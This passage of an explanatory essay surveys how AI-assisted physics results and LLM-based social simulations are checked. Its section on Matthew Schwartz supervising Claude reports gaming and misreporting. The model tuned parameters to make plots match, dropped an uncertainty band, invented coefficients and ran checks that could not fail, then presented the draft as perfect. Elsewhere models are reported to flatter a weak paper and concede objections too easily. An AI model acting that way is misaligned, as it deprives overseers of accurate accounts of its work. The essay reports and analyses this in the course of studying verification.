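where H(x) is the part of the Hamiltonian that belongs to place x, and x and y are too far apart for light to pass between them in time. A nonlinear theory needs extra terms, because moving "now" forward at y changes the state, and this may change the rule at x. GPT-5 proposed using this requirement, which dates back to work by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, to test nonlinear theories.

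Hsu used separate copies of models to generate and verify each step. One model proposed an argument or a calculation, others checked it for errors, and the process repeated until they agreed. Hsu used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, and supervised the work himself. He reports that this method is more reliable than accepting a model's first answer.

### What the criterion detects

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the criterion tests for a different property. A theory is local, in the sense he uses, if its Hamiltonian is a sum of parts that each involve only one place. He compared how linear and nonlinear theories fare:

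| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear theory that links distant places | Yes | No | No |
| Weinberg's type of theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's type of theory | No | No | No |

The test passes local theories and fails nonlocal ones, whether or not they are linear. It passes Weinberg's theory, the original example of a nonlinear theory that conflicts with relativity.

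Oppenheim uses two entangled particles to show what the criterion misses. Alice has one and Bob has the other, and if both measure spin in the same direction, they always get opposite results. Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term

λ⟨Z⟩Z

where Z represents the spin of his particle, ⟨Z⟩ is its average value in the current state, and λ is a constant. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice finds that her particle is up, Bob's must be down. Then ⟨Z⟩ is −1 and the term becomes −λZ. Alice's measurement has instantly changed the rule for Bob's particle, however far away he is. GPT-5's criterion takes no account of entanglement or measurement, so it can't detect this.

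Even Oppenheim, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, missed the flaw at first. In the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he said he had no reason to think the paper was wrong and complained mainly that Gisin and Polchinski had settled its question 35 years earlier. He later looked again, found the more serious problem, and updated the post.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. All three reviewed the paper without identifying the flaw and recognised it only after explicit prompting. GPT-5.1 did point out, without prompting, that the paper added nothing new. Gemini called it a breakthrough, then reversed that assessment as soon as Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 eventually told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one", but this is weak support for his argument, since a model that concedes so easily might also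 have accepted a bad objection.

Hsu's verifiers could check whether each equation followed from the last, and Oppenheim did not dispute the algebra. The mistake was in how the equations related to the question they were supposed to answer. The verifiers and the journal's reviewers evidently missed it.

### The case for Hsu's paper

Hsu replied under Oppenheim's post that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the criterion, and that the criterion may therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He added that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that it is notoriously hard to prove that no such theory can work. He had warned in his own account that language models confabulate and need human oversight.

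Kajuri's verdict falls between the two. He accepts that the criterion misses Weinberg's theory. Hsu argues that the theory would eventually break the requirement for distant places anyway, but Kajuri finds the argument inconclusive and suspects its conclusion is false. He still thinks the criterion could be useful against Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, where the link between distant places is hidden in the way the rule depends on the state. He would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had suggested the criterion.

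The value of this depends partly on whether the older argument already rules out Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. Oppenheim says it does. Kajuri says nobody has shown this in print, and notes that Kaplan and Rajendran also drop the assumption that a measurement collapses the quantum state. The example with Alice and Bob relies on that assumption, so it can't rule out their theory by itself.

Kajuri also found a problem that Oppenheim had not raised. In 1994 Torre and Varadarajan showed that, in more than two dimensions, the change from one arbitrary "now" to another generally can't be represented in the usual mathematical framework for quantum fields. Kajuri thinks this may invalidate the paper's starting point, and GPT-5 had not made the connection. Hsu answered that his criterion concerns individual small steps, which remain well defined, while the 1994 result concerns the accumulated effect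 of many such steps.

Given Hsu's reply, a narrower result about theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's may still hold. But the criterion still fails as a general test of nonlinear theories, because Weinberg's theory is a clear counterexample.

Other physicists disagreed about how bad the paper was compared with human work. Woit (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, wrote that the paper was not obviously nonsense and that an expert needed some effort to find its flaws. He feared that such papers would soon far outnumber the experts available to check them. In the comments, Sabine Hossenfelder called "nonsense" somewhat harsh. She said that people in the foundations of quantum mechanics confuse terms like nonlocality and nonlinearity all the time, and that GPT's work was probably no worse than the average publication. If she is right, the case is weaker evidence that the fault is peculiar to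 AI, but the fault will still spread faster if models make such papers easier to write.

### A formula for gluons

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (February 2026) describes a result that was much easier to check. It is a formula for a scattering amplitude of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way.

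Gluons have one of two spin orientations, called negative and positive helicity. Textbook arguments suggest that if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero. But these arguments assume that the gluons' momenta have no special alignment. The physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, identified an alignment for which the arguments fail and the amplitude isn't zero.

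Physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expressions were very complicated, and their complexity grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro found much simpler versions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

A pattern that holds in a few cases may not continue. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. A formula that fits every amplitude up to six gluons could likewise fail at seven.

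An internal version of GPT-5.2 then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. OpenAI calls the proof formal but doesn't say in its announcement that a computer checked each step. The physicists also confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building the amplitude for many particles out of amplitudes for fewer. This is far stronger evidence than the pattern, because if a formula is right for the smallest case and obeys a rule that determines each later case from the earlier ones, it is right for all of them.

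They also checked the formula against the soft theorem, which constrains what happens to an amplitude as one particle's energy approaches zero. Passing this test alone would not prove the formula, because a wrong formula might behave correctly only in that limit. But the test can help catch a mistake in the main argument because it checks the formula in a different way.

GPT-5.2 didn't need to be reliable, because the physicists had a precise definition of the amplitude and a recursion that could expose a wrong guess. The checks show that the formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons. They don't test whether that theory describes nature, which decades of experiments have addressed.

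The model's share of the credit is harder to determine. In 4 gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), an amplitudes specialist complains that the paper mentions AI only briefly, leaving readers to piece together who did what from the press release and a social media thread. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist quoted in OpenAI's announcement, had long suspected that computers could automate the search for simple formulas and thought this example especially well suited to AI. Success here is therefore weak evidence about problems where nobody has prepared the first few cases or knows what conditions a right answer must satisfy.

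### Supervising Claude through a calculation

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out a whole research project from written instructions alone. He chose a problem that was suitable for a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself. When electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but near one value, the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations break down. The project was to correct the prediction there.

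Schwartz first had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude worked through them one by one and saved a summary of each, because it worked better from notes it could look up than from a long conversation. After three days it had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and its plots matched expectations.

When Schwartz then read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying errors. One plot included an uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction moves when physicists vary certain arbitrary choices in the calculation. Claude had decided that one of the three kinds of variation was too large and left it out, then altered the curve to make it smoother. By then, Claude could no longer find any mistakes when Schwartz asked it to check.

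The worst error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything later in the paper depended on it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the problem immediately and needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part to rederive from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and the results that followed from it.

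Some of Claude's checks could not have exposed an error. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas gave the right result in a simpler limit, it invented coefficients in the documents it wrote and justified them by saying they had been constructed to be consistent. In another case, it simplified a formula in its code to a product of two factors. Setting one factor to 1 then automatically gave the expected answer, so the agreement was not evidence that the formula was right.

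Schwartz caught errors by questioning terms that looked odd, such as a stray ln 3, by telling Claude to derive results again from the beginning, and by leading it through the standard checks in his field. One of these checks uses the fact that the final prediction can't depend on μ, an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce to separate the parts of the calculation. If one part contains 3 ln μ, the others must together contain −3 ln μ. If they contain −2 ln μ, there is a mistake, even if nobody knows the right prediction. Every standard check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do.

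Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Agreement among all three was a good sign but not proof, and he found a few places where all of them had missed terms. None could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left an unwanted log(4π) in the result.

The project took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz would normally have expected it to take a year. He considers the paper a valuable contribution, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that physicists can test against collider data. The final plot looks much like the one Claude faked, so a reader comparing the two would have had little reason to prefer the correct one.

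Schwartz compares Claude with a student, whose work he would also have checked, but he notes that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. His account shows that an expert can get sound work from a model that often misreports its own checks. It doesn't show how someone without his knowledge would have fared, and it can't include any errors that he also missed. It also doesn't cover research in which the supervisor could not have solved the problem alone. The standard checks would still be available then, but nobody would be able to recognise a formula borrowed from the wrong system.

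### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it successfully with well-tested approximations and simulations. But, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, nobody had proved that the full quantum theory exists, which to mathematicians means that it makes sense when stated as a set of exact axioms. Proving this is the first step in one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Winning the prize also requires proving that the theory has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

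OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its models had produced an existence proof. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the wider claim covered quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and "completions" of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. OpenAI did not publish the proofs immediately. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that OpenAI gave its new results to outside experts it called "shepherds".

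A committee of five physicists shepherded the Yang–Mills proof. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, chaired the committee. Arthur Jaffe had spent much of his career on making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Michael Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The other members were Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

OpenAI had supplied a formal proof in Lean. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions and theorem statement matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. They later said that for a problem like Yang–Mills, this was the hard question, not whether the proof was valid.

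On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem by which OpenAI first asked to be judged was "a bit too weak". The proof was valid, but it did not show that the models had built Yang–Mills theory, because a different theory might have satisfied the same statement. Similarly, proving that an animal is a mammal that lives in the sea does not show that it is a whale, since it could be a seal.

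The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The theorem's statement was therefore too weak, but OpenAI's models had built the right theory. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on, another fault Lean can't detect.

The blog 4 gravitons had anticipated part of this difficulty, predicting that AI would take longer to solve Yang–Mills than other famous problems because solving it also meant persuading people that a particular set of axioms was the right one. Experts disagreed about which assumptions were acceptable, so one might consider the problem solved while another found the same solution worthless. The committee's tests are credible because its members know the field, but no computer can certify that they chose the right tests.

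### Criticism and secrecy

Woit, who blogs about theoretical physics from Columbia University, called the announcement a publicity stunt. On 25 November, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a passage that makes the same charge and focuses on the claim about the Standard Model. According to the passage, the theory OpenAI's models constructed has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, and nothing to reproduce the way the Standard Model's symmetries break. It concludes that OpenAI had not constructed a completion of the Standard Model.

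This objection concerns the difference between what a theorem states and what a company says about it. It doesn't affect the proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, and it could be right even if every line of the Lean code is valid. The committee had not yet assessed the Standard Model material when it was released.

Other critics objected to the secrecy. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish. The committee hoped to release the Lean proof the following week but was still holding back 1,147 pages. While it withheld them, only people it had chosen could look for errors or build on the work.

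The committee defended a short delay. It had not asked for the material, and it thought it should check an important claim before distributing it. It argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of publishing results with an account of what they do and don't establish. It compared the delay to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds papers for moderation.

But it also accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it. It called for a discussion under a professional society and, in the meantime, released everything it had, marking each item as unassessed and listing its known problems. This seems better than secrecy, at least for proofs. Readers who know that nobody has vetted a theorem's statement can treat it with suspicion, and outside experts can start work immediately. However, this arrangement relies on journalists and companies repeating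 the label.

### What a formal proof certifies

Most of these problems did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed on its statement long before anyone proved it. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which is precisely defined, have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set. Certifying Alpöge's proof therefore took only a day, whereas the Yang–Mills committee needed weeks because it also had to decide what the statement should be.

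A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its definitions and axioms, provided the checking software works. Anyone can therefore prove an impressive-sounding theorem by choosing convenient definitions. If a programmer defines "correct translation" as any grammatical English sentence, the proof checker Lean will accept a proof that a program translates whale codas correctly.

In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) asked Lean users for feedback on what he described as a proof of existence and the mass gap for Yang–Mills theory. It had 9,250 lines and no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. But it was built on his own framework, Recognition Science. Its final theorem is that certain objects have a property named "is_pure_su3_ym", and Lean interprets that name only through its definition in the code. Even if every step is valid, someone still has to read the definition and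 decide whether it describes the theory physicists use.

A formal proof doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why a result is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

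Formal proof can let physicists work beyond their own expertise. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a manuscript by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist who is not a mathematician. GPT-6 Astra acted as his mathematical collaborator and produced long, rigorous arguments that could be formalised in Lean. A physicist who can't follow such proofs may still be well qualified to judge whether the theorem makes physical sense. Lean can check the proofs, as long as the physicist understands the definitions.

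### A theory of quantum gravity

For some claims in physics, nobody can write down a theorem that would settle them. In a paper posted on 25 November 2026 and written with help from GPT-6 Astra, the physicist Chandrasekaran claimed to provide a quantum theory of gravity. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared the paper widely. Oppenheim responded in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that it was the work of a serious physicist but came nowhere near establishing such a theory.

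The paper follows an old strategy of starting with Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, and converting its quantities into quantum ones. Physicists have known of serious obstacles to this strategy since the 1980s. Oppenheim asked a group of Claude agents to list the obstacles from the literature and check whether the paper overcame each one. They found 21:

| What the paper does | Obstacles |
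|---|---|
| Solves the obstacle | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Doesn't mention it | 7 |

Oppenheim didn't check every detail of the agents' work, but he knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper's main claims are not established. The exercise also suggests that it is better to ask models specific questions based on a list of known obstacles than to ask whether a paper is good, because a physicist can check each answer against the paper.

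He points out that physicists have nothing like Lean for deciding whether a theory describes the world, and proposes three checks for any candidate theory of quantum gravity. The theory should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting the black hole's possible internal states. It should have the same symmetry as general relativity, whose laws don't depend on how physicists label points in space and time. And it should reduce to general relativity where quantum effects are negligible.

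By his account, the new paper falls short on all three. It calculates the entropy by an older method that doesn't count states, and part of the argument is circular. It takes the symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms. Its argument for recovering general relativity depends on a Hamiltonian that the paper never constructs.

These checks can rule out a theory without an experiment, but several rival theories might pass all three and still make different predictions about what happens inside a black hole.

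## Comparisons of simulated people with real ones

Researchers who use a language model to predict what people will say can often check the prediction by asking those people. Social scientists and polling firms have compared models' answers with people's many times since 2023. They call putting survey questions to a model instead of to people "silicon sampling".

### How a model stands in for people

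The researcher describes a person to the model, for example a 54-year-old Catholic woman in Ohio who votes Republican. She adds a survey question with its possible answers, and the model computes how probable each answer is as the next piece of text. She repeats this with hundreds of other descriptions that match the make-up of the population. To predict an experiment, she includes a message in the instructions for some of the simulated people and leaves it out for the rest:

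predicted effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

Suppose the message encourages vaccination, and people rate their willingness from 1 to 7.

| | Without message | With message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Simulated people | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |

The simulation gets the direction of the effect right but doubles its size, and both of its averages are at least a point too high. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) summarises work by Karetnikov and colleagues, who distinguish an effect's direction from its size and also ask whether agreement with human data extends to new populations, times and settings.

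The procedure still produces plausible answers when the model was trained on almost no text by or about the group. If the researcher describes a farmer in 1850, the model returns a number from 1 to 7 that some real farmer might have given, and it writes a fluent reason if she asks for one. A larger sample can make the result look more reliable. With 10,000 simulated farmers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, but this measures only how much the model's answers vary and would be just as small if the model were wrong about farmers altogether.

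### Early agreement and early doubts

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that a model prompted with demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. Researchers began to use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model match those in a human population. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) quotes the psychologist Igor Grossmann asking, "What is your ground truth marker?" He added that any social science study faces this question, since human samples can be unrepresentative too.

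James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated answers varied too little and that small changes to the prompt could alter the results. Researchers who compare only averages can miss the lack of variation. If half of a population rates a politician at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, the average is 50. A model that gives every simulated person a rating of 50 matches this average but doesn't reproduce the split.

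Some instability in models' answers comes from features of a question that should not matter. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, describes a test that used the American Community Survey to measure how strongly models favour whichever answer is labelled "A".

### Predicting unpublished experiments

Models have done much better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been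 in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

This result is hard to dismiss, because GPT-4 could not have memorised those answers. But predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that GPT-4 systematically estimated effects at about twice their real size.

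An error of this size can leave an experiment with too few participants. As a rule of thumb, a researcher needs about 16/d² people per group to detect an effect of d standard deviations with 80% probability. If the model predicts an effect of 0.2, she recruits 400 people per group. If the real effect is 0.1, she needs 1,600, and with only 400 she would detect it less than a third of the time. She could halve the model's predictions before choosing a sample size, but in a new field she wouldn't know whether they were still double the real effects.

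Other tests also found that models predict some kinds of result better than others. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The models that predicted the effects of switching on pairs of genes had a similar weakness.

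Rotem Monsa's team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from a psychiatric manual and one from an astrology textbook, and predict how people would answer before anyone had filled them in. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, the model predicted the average answers well for both. The answers to the astrology questionnaire were less consistent with each other, which suggests that star signs don't describe coherent personality traits. A model can therefore predict people's answers to a questionnaire even when the theory behind it has no scientific support.

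### Copies of individuals

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person. Companies sell such twins for market research, and one startup recently raised $100 million. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances. They then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article.

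For each answer on a fixed scale, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 5 when the person answers 3 scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers to each question.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
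|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% was only 12 percentage points higher than the 63% scored by random answers. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation somewhat but made almost no difference to accuracy. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

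Two earlier tests had been more favourable. One, based on two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people, reported that twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated them later. Peng and colleagues note that this test's data are not public, and that both tests used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data.

Their own results support this suspicion. People tend to stay with an option preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed. If the researchers had tested only the classic version, they would have concluded that the twins shared this human tendency. The twins also showed perfect knowledge on questions with right answers, which made them worse imitations of people.

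GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the best correlation, 0.23, ahead of newer models including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models have since come out, so these figures may understate what twins can do now.

### Why the correlations are so different

The correlations of 0.85 and 0.20 measure different things. Hewitt and colleagues compared effects across experiments, after averaging over many people, while Peng and colleagues compared people within each question.

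Suppose almost everyone answers about 2 to one question, 4 to a second and 6 to a third. A model that gives every simulated person those answers predicts very well which question gets the highest answers, but it can't predict which people will answer higher than others. The interview-based twins had a higher correlation partly because the researchers calculated it across questions for each person. Averaging across people also removes the individual differences that models are bad at predicting.

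Predicting an effect also involves subtracting one average from another, which can cancel a model's errors. In the vaccination example, the simulated people were a full point too willing without the message. They were too willing by about the same amount with it, so most of the error cancelled out. Peng and colleagues compared their twins' average answers directly with those of real people, so errors could not cancel in this way. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to the error from surveying roughly ten real people.

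Neither explanation accounts for the default effect, where the twins missed a difference between groups because the experiment was unfamiliar. Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished experiments were also new to GPT-4, but they tested written messages on American adults, and there is a great deal of writing about how Americans respond to messages. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can help choose which of ten messages to test on Americans, but they give much less reason to trust its predictions about which individuals will be persuaded.

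### Results from 2026

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated people who discuss a decision before making it. They used three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. In one, people choose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether and in which direction each treatment would affect people deciding alone. For groups of equals and for leaders with advisers, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons.

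Random guessing would get at least five of the six directions right about 11% of the time, so the group result is encouraging but weak. The experiments were also published well before the test, and the idea behind the epidemic question is one of the most famous in psychology, so GPT-4o may have learned in training what such experiments usually find. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which treatments to test on people, and their evidence supports that modest use.

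Opinion polls have been harder to simulate. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments by the polling firm Verasight. One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and combinations of models didn't solve the problem. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the pattern fits Peng and colleagues' finding about classic and new experiments. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model may do well by repeating figures close to those in its training data.

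In a separate test, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions in December 2025 and put those questions to 2,000 American adults. The firm's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that simulated answers failed to reproduce the human ones on both political and non-political subjects.

The Pew Research Center, which surveys public opinion, uses simulated respondents only for its own experiments and not for published results. In May 2026 it said studies had found that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Bickley reports that the *Nature* paper instead found somewhat better predictions for Republican samples. Both findings may be right, because the first concerns opinions and the second concerns responses to messages. A researcher who corrects for a model's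 political bias on one task therefore can't assume that the same correction will work on another.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Researchers can reduce these errors by surveying some real people as well. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways to use model predictions alongside human answers, including a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

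corrected average = simulated average for everyone + average of (real − simulated) among the people surveyed

A random survey of real people lets a researcher correct for a model's bias, even if the model is poor. Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. The researcher surveys 200 real people at random and finds 52% support, while the simulation of those same 200 gives 60%. The simulation is 8 points too high for this group, so she lowers the overall figure from 62% to 54%.

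The better the model predicts individuals, the more she gains over using the 200 real answers alone. If the real and simulated answers have a correlation of r, the simulation can reduce the variance of her estimate by at most a fraction r². With the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, the reduction is at most 4%, so her estimate could be about as precise as one from 208 real people. With a correlation of 0.70, it could be as precise as one from almost 400.

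Developers can also train models further on human data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that training on past experiments brought predictions for new studies 26% closer to the distribution of real answers. When the training data included other conditions from the same study, the improvement was 71%. The benefit was larger for cases closer to what people had already measured, as expected under distribution shift.

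### Groups, events and policies with little data

Both remedies require people who can answer. The difficulty is greater for cultures that have produced little of the text models learn from, and existing tests already show signs of this. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports correct predictions for 78% of 276 field experiments in economics, but particular difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that accuracy was worse for studies about gender or in non-Western settings. The overall figure of 78% therefore doesn't show how accurate predictions would be for a village whose language hardly appears online.

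Even in the United States, Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Monsa told the Chinese news site ScienceNet (2026) that the questionnaire results would probably be weaker in other languages and cultures, because models learn mainly from English text. Members of the laboratory are testing this prediction with models in other languages.

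Researchers can check simulated villagers' answers by asking real villagers, but they can't check a simulated response to an unprecedented event until the event happens. Models have become good at forecasting in general. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July 2026 report that models have probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. But success on a large set of questions is weak evidence that a model can predict how people would behave in a kind of emergency they have never faced. Verasight's results on newer questions suggest that even opinion about recent events can be hard to simulate.

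Untried policies raise a further difficulty because adopting them may change how people behave. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can stop holding when a policy changes, because people adapt to the new rules. A model trained on what people wrote under the old rules may accurately predict what they would tell a pollster about a new tax but not how they would try to avoid paying it.

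There may be no settled opinion to predict. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. He argues that an election forecast can use any method because officials will count the ballots. The share of people who would vote for a candidate today is a much vaguer quantity. Opinion about a policy that nobody has heard of is vaguer still, since many people will form a view only when asked.

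### The dispute over validation

In agent-based modelling, researchers program many simulated individuals, let them interact and watch how the whole population behaves. Schelling's model of segregation is an early example. These models have long been hard to validate because quite different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern. Replacing the rules with a language model makes the individuals more lifelike, but the researcher can no longer read the rule behind a decision, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out.

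In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that validation is the central challenge for simulations of people that use language models. They reviewed 35 papers and found that 22 used subjective judgements, such as whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, as their only main method of validation. Of these, 15 used no other method at all. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate how believable its own output was.

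They also object that researchers often validate the wrong thing. Someone who simulates a social network usually wants to know how changing its algorithm would affect its users, but papers tend to check whether the simulated posts resemble real ones. A model could write realistic posts and still be wrong about whether a new algorithm would make people angrier.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), by Jacy Anthis and colleagues, defends the method and defines its goal as accurate, verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Anthis accepts that current simulations are less varied than people, biased, too eager to please and poor at generalising to new settings, but he thinks research can solve these problems. He told Stanford HAI that another year of work could bring substantial improvements, and that social scientists need tools that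 can keep pace with rapid social change.

Hewitt and colleagues' results support Anthis's optimism for survey experiments, where researchers can repeatedly compare predictions with people's responses. Larooij and Törnberg's criticism is stronger where no such comparison is possible. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly simulate new social phenomena, often without baseline human data. Some of these phenomena are too large or too ethically sensitive to study directly, which is much of the reason for simulating them. Anthis's definition requires verifiable data, so it would exclude many of these uses until someone finds a way to check them.

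*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on whether results still hold when the set-up changes. If a simulated town accepts a new tax with one model and riots with another, at least one result is wrong. Even if the town accepts the tax with every model, the result may be wrong because the models may share a mistake.

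### Agents mistaken about their surroundings

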